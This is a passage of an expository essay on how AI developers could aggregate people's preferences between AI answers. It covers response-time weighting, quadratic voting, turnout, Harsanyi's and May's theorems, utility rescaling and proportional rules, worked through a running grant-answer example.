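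In the grant example, low-income students' choices have an average weight of 10 and almost always favor the grant answer, so they contribute 10 each on average. High-income students' choices have an average weight of about 2.16. They choose the grant answer 27% of the time and the alternative 73% of the time, so they contribute 2.16 × (0.27 − 0.73), or about −1. We can multiply these averages because, in the model, a person's choice and response time are independent once we know d and b. The overall average is

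0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2,

which is correct even though the grant answer wins only 41.5% of comparisons. The method needs just one anonymous choice from each student.

The weights depend on the threshold b, which the developer must estimate. Echenique and colleagues do this using the fastest responses. How rare these are depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel, not on people's preferences. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all response times t. When λ is large, only very fast responses contribute much to this average, and

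L(λ) ≈ K × e^(−b√(2λ)),

where K depends on people's preferences. The estimate −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b as λ grows, but slowly because of K. Comparing L(λ) with L(4λ) cancels K:

b ≈ (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

In the grant example with λ = 50, the first estimate is 0.33 and the second is 0.43, while the true value is 0.5. A higher λ reduces this error but requires more data, because the estimate then depends on fewer responses.

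Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimated average difference converges to the true one even when the developer has to estimate b. They extend the method to many options whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. With enough data, a developer can choose an option with average utility as close as they like to the best available. The distortion is 1, while a developer who sees choices without response times cannot guarantee a distortion below f.

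#### A test on choices between rewards

Echenique and colleagues ran a test on 13,793 choices that 98 people had made in an earlier experiment. Each choice was between a smaller reward that day and a larger one a day to a year later. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to reward size and delay. They averaged the 98 fits, then tried to recover that average from random samples of up to 5,000 choices, without using information about who made each choice.

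They compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two estimates give the same relative weights to reward and delay. The response-time method reached about 0.998, and the standard fit leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These values correspond to angles from the target of about 3.6 degrees and 6.3 to 6.8 degrees, respectively. Both estimates were close to the target, so these data leave little room for improvement.

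Averaging the individual fits gives more weight to people who chose more consistently, so the target is also not a direct measure of average utility. The test suggests that response times can partly replace records of who made each choice, but it does not show that either method recovers the average of people's actual gains and losses.

#### Slow readers and hasty choices

People need time to read the options before they start deciding. Suppose reading adds 0.2 units to every response time. A low-income student who decides in 0.05 units would then take 0.25, which would lower the weight of their choice from 8.0 to 0.3. If everyone's reading time is the same, Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract it by also using L(9λ). They have no exact correction for reading times that vary between people, and reading times for long AI answers probably would vary.

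The method also works only if everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds vary, the estimate of b approaches the lowest threshold in the group. An indifferent person whose threshold is half as high decides four times as fast, so a student in a hurry can look like one with a lot at stake. Developers can estimate separate thresholds for known groups, such as people using different interfaces, but not for each person from a single choice.

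Response times are easy to record, but standard datasets of comparisons between AI answers do not yet include them. People could also gain influence by clicking quickly if they knew that faster choices counted for more.

### Paying for votes

Asking people how strongly they feel works better if exaggerating costs them something. In quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes as they like, but the price is the square of the number they buy. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyzes this method for a choice between two options.

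Suppose v votes cost v² cents, the grant answer is worth $10 to each low-income student, and avoiding it is worth $1 to each high-income student. Every student believes that each vote they buy raises the chance of their preferred outcome by 2 percentage points. A vote is then worth 20 cents to a low-income student. The tenth vote costs 100 − 81 = 19 cents and the eleventh would cost 21, so the student buys ten. A vote is worth 2 cents to a high-income student, who buys one for a cent because the second would cost three. In a group of 100 students, the grant answer wins by

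20 × 10 − 80 × 1 = 120 votes.

The margin is proportional to the total gain in utility. If each vote had a smaller effect on the outcome, everyone would buy fewer votes, but low-income students would still buy about ten times as many as high-income students.

The square matters because it makes the price of an additional vote rise in proportion to the number already bought. If v votes cost v³ cents instead, people would buy votes roughly in proportion to the square root of their stakes. Each low-income student would then buy only about 3.2 times as many votes as each high-income student, and the grant answer would lose, with about 63 votes for it for every 80 against.

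#### Strategic buyers

People's votes are proportional to their stakes only if everyone believes an extra vote has the same effect. Lalley and Weyl show that the effect is not quite the same for everyone when people respond strategically to each other. In their model, each person's value for the outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, which everyone knows. If one option has the higher average value, someone with an extreme preference for the other may buy enough votes to change the result alone. But the chance that a group contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the group grows.

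This proof assumes that people act alone. If a low-income student could open ten accounts and buy one vote with each, ten votes would cost 10 cents instead of $1. A company using quadratic voting would therefore have to verify its voters' identities.

#### Wealth and vote budgets

Quadratic voting measures stakes by willingness to pay. If low-income students would pay only $5 for the grant answer and high-income students would pay $2 to avoid it, each low-income student would cast 5 votes for every 2 cast by a high-income student. In a group of 20 low-income and 80 high-income students, the grant answer would lose 160 to 100.

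The company could instead give everyone the same budget of credits to spend across many questions. Wealthier people could no longer buy more influence, and low-income students could save their credits for the grant question. But people with more at stake on every question would have no more credits than anyone else, so the budget would remove overall differences in stakes, much as dividing ratings by their standard deviation does.

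### Turning out to vote

When voting takes effort, turnout can also show how much people care about the outcome. In the simplest version of Krishna and Morgan's model, where that effort is uniformly distributed across voters, turnout is roughly proportional to people's stakes.

Krishna and Morgan (2012) extend the result to other distributions of voting costs. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote approaches zero, so only people with very low costs still vote. Within that narrow range, any smooth distribution with some people near zero cost is close to uniform. The share of people who vote approaches zero, but the number of voters keeps growing, and the option with higher average utility almost certainly wins. Even an option that 90% of people oppose would almost certainly win if the other 10% had, on average, more than nine times as much at stake.

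The result holds for simple majority rule but not for supermajorities. Krishna and Morgan show that under a two-thirds rule, an answer's supporters need four times as much at stake as its opponents to win. Twice as much is not enough, because the rule also makes an opponent's vote more likely to be decisive, which increases opponents' turnout. Supporters of the grant answer have 0.2 × 10 = 2 units at stake per student in the population, and opponents have 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The ratio is 2.5, so the grant answer would lose under this rule.

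#### Why people vote

Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, object that the chance of deciding a large election is too small to explain why people vote. They cite an estimate of about 1 in 60 million for the 2008 American presidential election. At those odds, even someone who valued the result at $1 million would expect to gain less than two cents by voting. Many people vote anyway, presumably because they get something from voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing their duty.

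Once many people vote for such reasons, the chance of casting a deciding vote becomes negligible, and so does the extra turnout it produces among people with more at stake. If the burdens and rewards of voting are unrelated to people's preferences, voters are a representative sample of the population. The grant answer would then get about 20% of the votes in a large election, whether turnout was 10% or 90%.

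If the costs and rewards of voting are related to preferences, as when low-income students have less time to vote, turnout can favor either side. Kaplow and Kominers find that turnout can still reflect how much voters have at stake if people who care more about the result also get more satisfaction from voting, but that other plausible assumptions lead to quite different outcomes.

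## Which answer should count when they disagree?

A company that knew exactly how much each student gained or lost from the grant answer would still have to decide whether to follow the average or the majority. That is an ethical choice, and each side has a well-known theorem in its favor.

### The case for average utility

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used choices under risk to argue for adding up utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises. Each person's evaluation of gambles and the moral evaluation of gambles both follow expected utility theory, and one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. These premises imply that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's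 utilities.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Let each person's utility run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let V be moral value, with V = 0 when both get their worst outcomes. Suppose Ann could get something worth a to her, and Bob something worth b to him. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get these things or both get their worst outcomes. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the good thing while the other gets the worst outcome. Ann has a 50% chance of her good thing either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his, so the two gambles are equally good. Because moral value also follows expected utility,

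½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

V(0, 0) is zero, so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). An outcome worth a to Ann is as good for her as getting her best outcome with probability a, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so V(a, b) is a weighted sum of a and b.

The theorem does not specify the weights. In the grant example, the weighted sum is higher for the grant answer only if a unit of utility for a low-income student has more than 40% of the weight of a unit for a high-income student.

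Another of Harsanyi's arguments makes the weights equal. If you had to choose between the answers without knowing which customer you would be, and had an equal chance of being any of them, each answer's expected utility would be its average utility across customers. The grant answer would then be the better choice. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) reports that experiments that put people in this position tend to produce utilitarian choices.

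One objection is that a weighted sum leaves out fairness. If two equally needy students want the same scholarship, giving it to either one produces the same total utility as tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but with equal weights the sum cannot rank it higher. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 to argue that moral evaluation need not follow expected utility theory.

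*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) explains a different objection, raised by Amartya Sen and John Weymark. The utilities in the theorem represent how a person ranks gambles, but they may not measure well-being. Someone might be indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing because they dislike risk, even if $40 would give them much less than half the well-being of $100.

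Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options that involve no risk. They prove that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum. Their result connects the theorem to utilitarianism but still allows unequal weights.

### The case for majority rule

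In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The rule must give a result for every possible set of votes. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). Finally, if some voters switch to an option, the switch must never hurt that option and must break any tie in its favor.

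To see why, suppose the votes are evenly split. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters, and neutrality means that neither option can win when both have the same number. The result must be a tie, so if one more person votes for an option, that option wins. A similar argument works for an odd number of voters.

Two voting rules from earlier would select the grant answer, but each breaks one of May's conditions. Giving each low-income student ten votes breaks anonymity, and letting the grant answer pass with one-eleventh of the vote breaks neutrality. The Encyclopedia points out that breaking neutrality is sometimes justified, as when a jury presumes a defendant innocent.

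May's theorem applies to rules that depend only on votes. It gives no reason to ignore how much people gain or lose when that information is available.

Another argument for majority rule is that people who must live under a decision should have an equal say in it. Nobody can then declare that one citizen's interests matter more than another's. This argument is stronger for an election than for a reward model, because the people comparing AI answers are often hired labelers, and most of the product's users never compare anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that using only rankings is easier to justify for a voting method than for a method of evaluating welfare.

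### Intense minorities

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when, as in the grant example, a minority cares much more about a decision than the majority does. He doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem.

Rules that protect minorities usually protect them whether or not they care much. If the company needed 90% of the vote to remove an answer, the grant answer would stay, but so would an answer that 20% of customers barely preferred and everyone else hated.

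In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan try to weigh respect for the majority against respect for strong preferences. They calculate a loss for each method when majority rule and Borda's method rank two options differently. The loss from majority rule is the Borda lead it overrides, as a share of the higher Borda score. The loss from Borda's method is the vote lead it overrides, as a share of the majority's votes.

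In the earlier 60/40 example, option a has 1.2 Borda points per person and option b has 1.4, so majority rule, which picks a, loses 0.2/1.4, or 14%, of the available Borda points. Borda's method picks b, which 40 people prefer to a, instead of a, which 60 prefer to b, so its loss in majority support is (60 − 40)/60, or 33%. Nitzan and Nitzan find that majority rule also has a lower expected loss than Borda's method across possible populations, although plurality does better than majority rule in a separate comparison.

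Their method can't settle Dahl's problem, because it uses positions in a ranking to measure how strongly people feel. Majority rule and Borda's method always agree when there are only two options, so both costs are zero in the grant example no matter how much low-income students stand to gain.

### Comparing gains between people

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. If he was right, the claim that low-income students gain ten times as much as high-income students lose has no scientific basis.

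Harsanyi (2008) replies in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, will usually consider which friend would enjoy the concert most. Harsanyi argues that people's utilities differ because of their biology, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes to utility in everyone. We know little about those laws, so our comparisons are often wrong, especially between people from very different backgrounds, but these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.

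Harsanyi accepts that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much pleasure other people get from abstract art that means nothing to us. The grant example seems easier, since we can estimate how much aid a student would receive and what difference it would make. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparisons between people, partly with Edgeworth's idea of a smallest noticeable improvement.

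Rejecting these comparisons would also weaken part of the case for majority rule. Someone who thinks gains and losses can't be compared has no grounds for saying that the majority's choice does more good overall, because that claim usually depends on people having similar stakes. They would have to rely on the argument that everyone should have an equal say.

### Extreme and exaggerated preferences

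If utilities have no upper limit, one person can outweigh everyone else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Similarly, if one customer in a thousand gains 2,000 units of utility from answers that promote a conspiracy theory, and the other 999 lose 1 each, those answers raise average utility.

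A defender of average utility can reply that such large gains are implausible, because this customer would have to benefit 200 times as much as a low-income student who learns how to pay for college. But if the gain were that large, the defender would have to count it.

People who exaggerate their gains distort the measurement of average utility, but this doesn't show that average utility is the wrong goal. The company could charge people for influence, as quadratic voting does, or check their reports against outcomes. It could also limit everyone's influence by putting their utilities on the same scale.

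### Choosing the scale

Relative utilitarianism sets the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1 before averaging. Karni and Weymark justify it by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises. Under this condition, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options on this scale, and nobody else cares, then neither option is better. They prove that everyone's utilities must then have equal weight.

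Karni and Weymark present this scale as an ethical choice, and they acknowledge that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They quote Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacities rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration."

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. When there are only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the rule becomes majority rule. The grant answer averages 0.2 and the alternative averages 0.8. The same kind of rescaling left unequal stakes out of Merrill's simulations.

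Another possibility is to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. With two options, this also removes all differences in stakes. A low-income student's gain of 10 becomes a gain of 2, and a high-income student's loss of 1 becomes a loss of 2.

With more options, the result depends on what else is on the list. Suppose we add one or more wrong answers about a college deadline, which are equally bad for everyone. The table shows the grant answer's average lead over the original alternative.

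| Other answers on the list | Original utilities | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Two wrong answers, each worth −6 | 1.2 | −0.008 | 0.017 |
| One wrong answer worth −10 | 1.2 | 0.020 | 0.067 |

The units differ between columns, so only the signs are comparable. In the last row, utilities range from −10 to 10 for a low-income student and from −10 to 0 for a high-income student. On the equal-range scale, the grant answer therefore gains half a unit for each low-income student and loses a tenth of a unit for each high-income student. It wins even though nobody's feelings about the grant have changed and nobody would choose the wrong answer.

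The middle row shows that the two scales can disagree. Equal variance also depends on the number of wrong answers. With only one wrong answer worth −6, the grant answer would lose narrowly on both scales.

A company could avoid this by setting the scale once, using a broad range of possible events in people's lives. The grant answer's value would then not depend on which other answers were available. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that scales running from what people want least to what they want most have trouble with adaptive preferences. For example, low-income students who have given up on college might see little benefit in reading about a grant that could pay for it.

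### Choosing between moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. If the theories measure value on a common scale, the person can multiply the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is right, then add the results. Choosing the option with the highest total is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. It works like maximizing average utility, with theories in place of people and probabilities in place of population shares.

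Some theories only rank options, and others may not share a common scale. For such cases, William MacAskill (2016), in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem*, proposes a version of Borda's method that treats theories as voters and weights each one's vote by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to a theory that ranks three options a, b, c and a 40% probability to one that ranks them b, c, a, the same rankings as in the 60/40 example. Borda's method again picks b, even though the more probable theory favors a.

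MacAskill prefers Borda's method to methods that always choose a Condorcet winner. One of his reasons is that with Condorcet methods, becoming more confident in a theory can lead someone to choose an option that is worse according to that theory.

Christian Tarsney (2019), in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice*, makes two main objections to MacAskill's proposal. One is that Borda's method treats every step in a ranking as the same size, which adds information a purely ordinal theory does not contain. The other is that the result depends on how we divide up the options. In the 60/40 example, adding a slightly worse copy of *a* changes the winner from *b* to *a*.

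MacAskill proposes measuring how much of the space of possible actions each option takes up, so that splitting an option in two does not give it extra influence. Tarsney doubts there is a natural way to do this. Procaccia and colleagues' method for handling near-duplicate AI answers raises a similar question. Tarsney suggests using a Condorcet method instead, which would pick a in the 60/40 example.

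If theories do measure the size of differences but have no common scale, another option is to rescale them to have equal variance. MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020) argue for this in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, on the grounds that it gives each theory an equal say.

The parallel between people and theories is imperfect. People can have a right to an equal say, whereas a theory should have influence only to the extent that it is likely to be right. Comparing people may also be easier than comparing theories, because people share much of their psychology and we can observe how events affect their lives.

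### A few serious losses

Average utility favors the minority in the grant example, but it can also favor a majority while a minority suffers. In an example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. To rescue him immediately, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Suppose the interruption would reduce each of a million viewers' utility by 1 unit and spare Jones a loss of 10,000. Average utility would be higher if the station left Jones there until the match ended, and a majority of viewers might vote to do that.

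Scanlon argues that we should compare people's claims one at a time. No single viewer has a claim as strong as Jones's, so the station should rescue him. The same reasoning would favor the grant answer, because each low-income student has more at stake than any high-income student.

The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Harsanyi points out that average utility requires us to compare gains and losses between people, while maximin requires us to compare how well off they are.

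The grant example gives only gains and losses, which are not enough to apply maximin. Suppose low-income students have a utility of 50 with the alternative answer and high-income students have 80. The grant answer changes these to 60 and 79, so it is better under maximin. But if everyone had a utility of 50 with the alternative, the grant answer would lower high-income students to 49 and would be worse under maximin.

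Maximin protects the worst-off people however much others lose. If low-income students had 50 and high-income students had 80, maximin would justify a loss of 20 for every high-income student if it gave each low-income student another 0.01.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that if we can compare both differences and levels of utility, any rule that ranks options using everyone's utilities and meets several conditions must follow either total utility, except possibly in ties, or leximin. Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. The conditions include that people who are indifferent must not affect the result, and that someone who will be best off either way must not always get what they want.

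Prioritarianism avoids this choice by adding up a transformed version of each person's utility, such as its square root, so that gains to worse-off people count for more. This requires a meaningful zero point for utility as well as a common scale. It also doesn't fully solve Scanlon's problem, because enough viewers could still outweigh Jones.

### Proportional rules

A group can also divide its choices between options. The simplest way is to pick a person at random and use their favorite, so each option's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. The company would then show the grant answer 20% of the time. Average utility would be 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 higher than if the company always showed the alternative.

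This guarantees a minority some influence but, like majority rule, doesn't account for stakes. The grant answer would still appear 20% of the time even if low-income students barely preferred it. If the company knew each customer's income and could give everyone their preferred answer, average utility would rise by 0.2 × 10 = 2.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to approximate a proportional rule with pooled comparisons. The share of people who rank an option first cannot be calculated exactly from win rates, but it can be no larger than the option's lowest win rate, because those people choose it over every rival. Kim and colleagues therefore make each option's probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

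In the color example, the lowest win rates are 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green. These add up to 100%, so the method gives each color a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. In the three-answer example, the lowest win rates of A, B and C are 60%, 40% and 10%, which add up to 110%. Dividing by that total gives A a probability of 55%, although 60% of people rank it first. Choosing with these probabilities gives an average utility of about 4.5, compared with 6 for always choosing A.

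The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If a share w of people rank an option first, they cannot raise its probability above (w + 1)/2. A 20% minority could never raise its first choice's probability above 60%, and the limit is often lower.

A rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner can't be proportional in this sense, because it gives every other option a probability of zero, even if some people rank that option first.

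Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Movies selected by ordinary RLHF won 78% of comparisons against randomly chosen movies, while those selected by the proportional method won 60%. But the proportional method gave every movie a selection probability of at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings, whereas RLHF gave some people's favorites zero probability.

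### How people combine other people's rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim tested which rules people follow when they choose for others. In January 2021, they asked 405 students in Zurich to make decisions for groups of five online workers. Each option assigned work tasks to the group. The students had read about the tasks and saw how the workers ranked the options. But they did not know which worker would do which task under each option, so they could not substitute their own views about which tasks were better. A quarter of the students were making a decision for a real group, but none of them knew whether or when their choice would count.

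The researchers used 17 sets of rankings that distinguish between voting rules. In one of them, three workers rank the options c, b, a and two rank them a, b, c. Option c is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, but 61% of students chose b, which is all five workers' second choice.

The researchers then matched each student with the rule that best fit their choices. If a first choice is worth 1 point and a last choice is worth 0, about 62.5% of students acted as if a second choice was worth more than half a point, which favors compromise even more than Borda's method does. Fewer than 5% followed the basic Condorcet rule, and 10.6% followed some method that chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one.

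This preference for compromise would not necessarily help an option that benefits a minority. If 80% of people ranked the grant answer last, a student trying to avoid last choices would reject it, even if those people only slightly preferred the other options.

Another test suggests that the students used rankings to judge how strongly the workers felt. Three workers ranked the options b > a > c, one ranked them a > b > c, and one ranked them a > c > b. When all three options were available, 63% of the students chose a, although three of the five workers preferred b. When c was unavailable but still appeared in the rankings, 57% chose a. When the researchers removed c from the rankings as well, 0.7% chose a.

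The full rankings show that one worker likes b even less than c, which most of the group ranks last. Without c, students can see only that three workers prefer b to a and two prefer a to b. The independence condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two, but most of these students used the extra information.

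The students also estimated how much workers would need to be paid to do their first-, second- and third-choice tasks. Those estimates partly predicted how the students scored the rankings. But Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that the students cared about the rankings themselves, and not just as evidence of how strong the workers' preferences were.

The results were similar in samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden. When the Zurich students chose on behalf of five Swiss citizens which political party would receive a donation, they favored compromise somewhat less often, but most still did not follow the majority. In a later version of the paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim add that rules that are hard to manipulate tend to produce outcomes people find unappealing.

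Nearly all of these students followed the three-to-two majority, but they saw only rankings, so the experiment does not show what people would choose if they knew the size of each person's gain or loss. They might have chosen differently if they had known that the two workers in the minority had ten times as much at stake.
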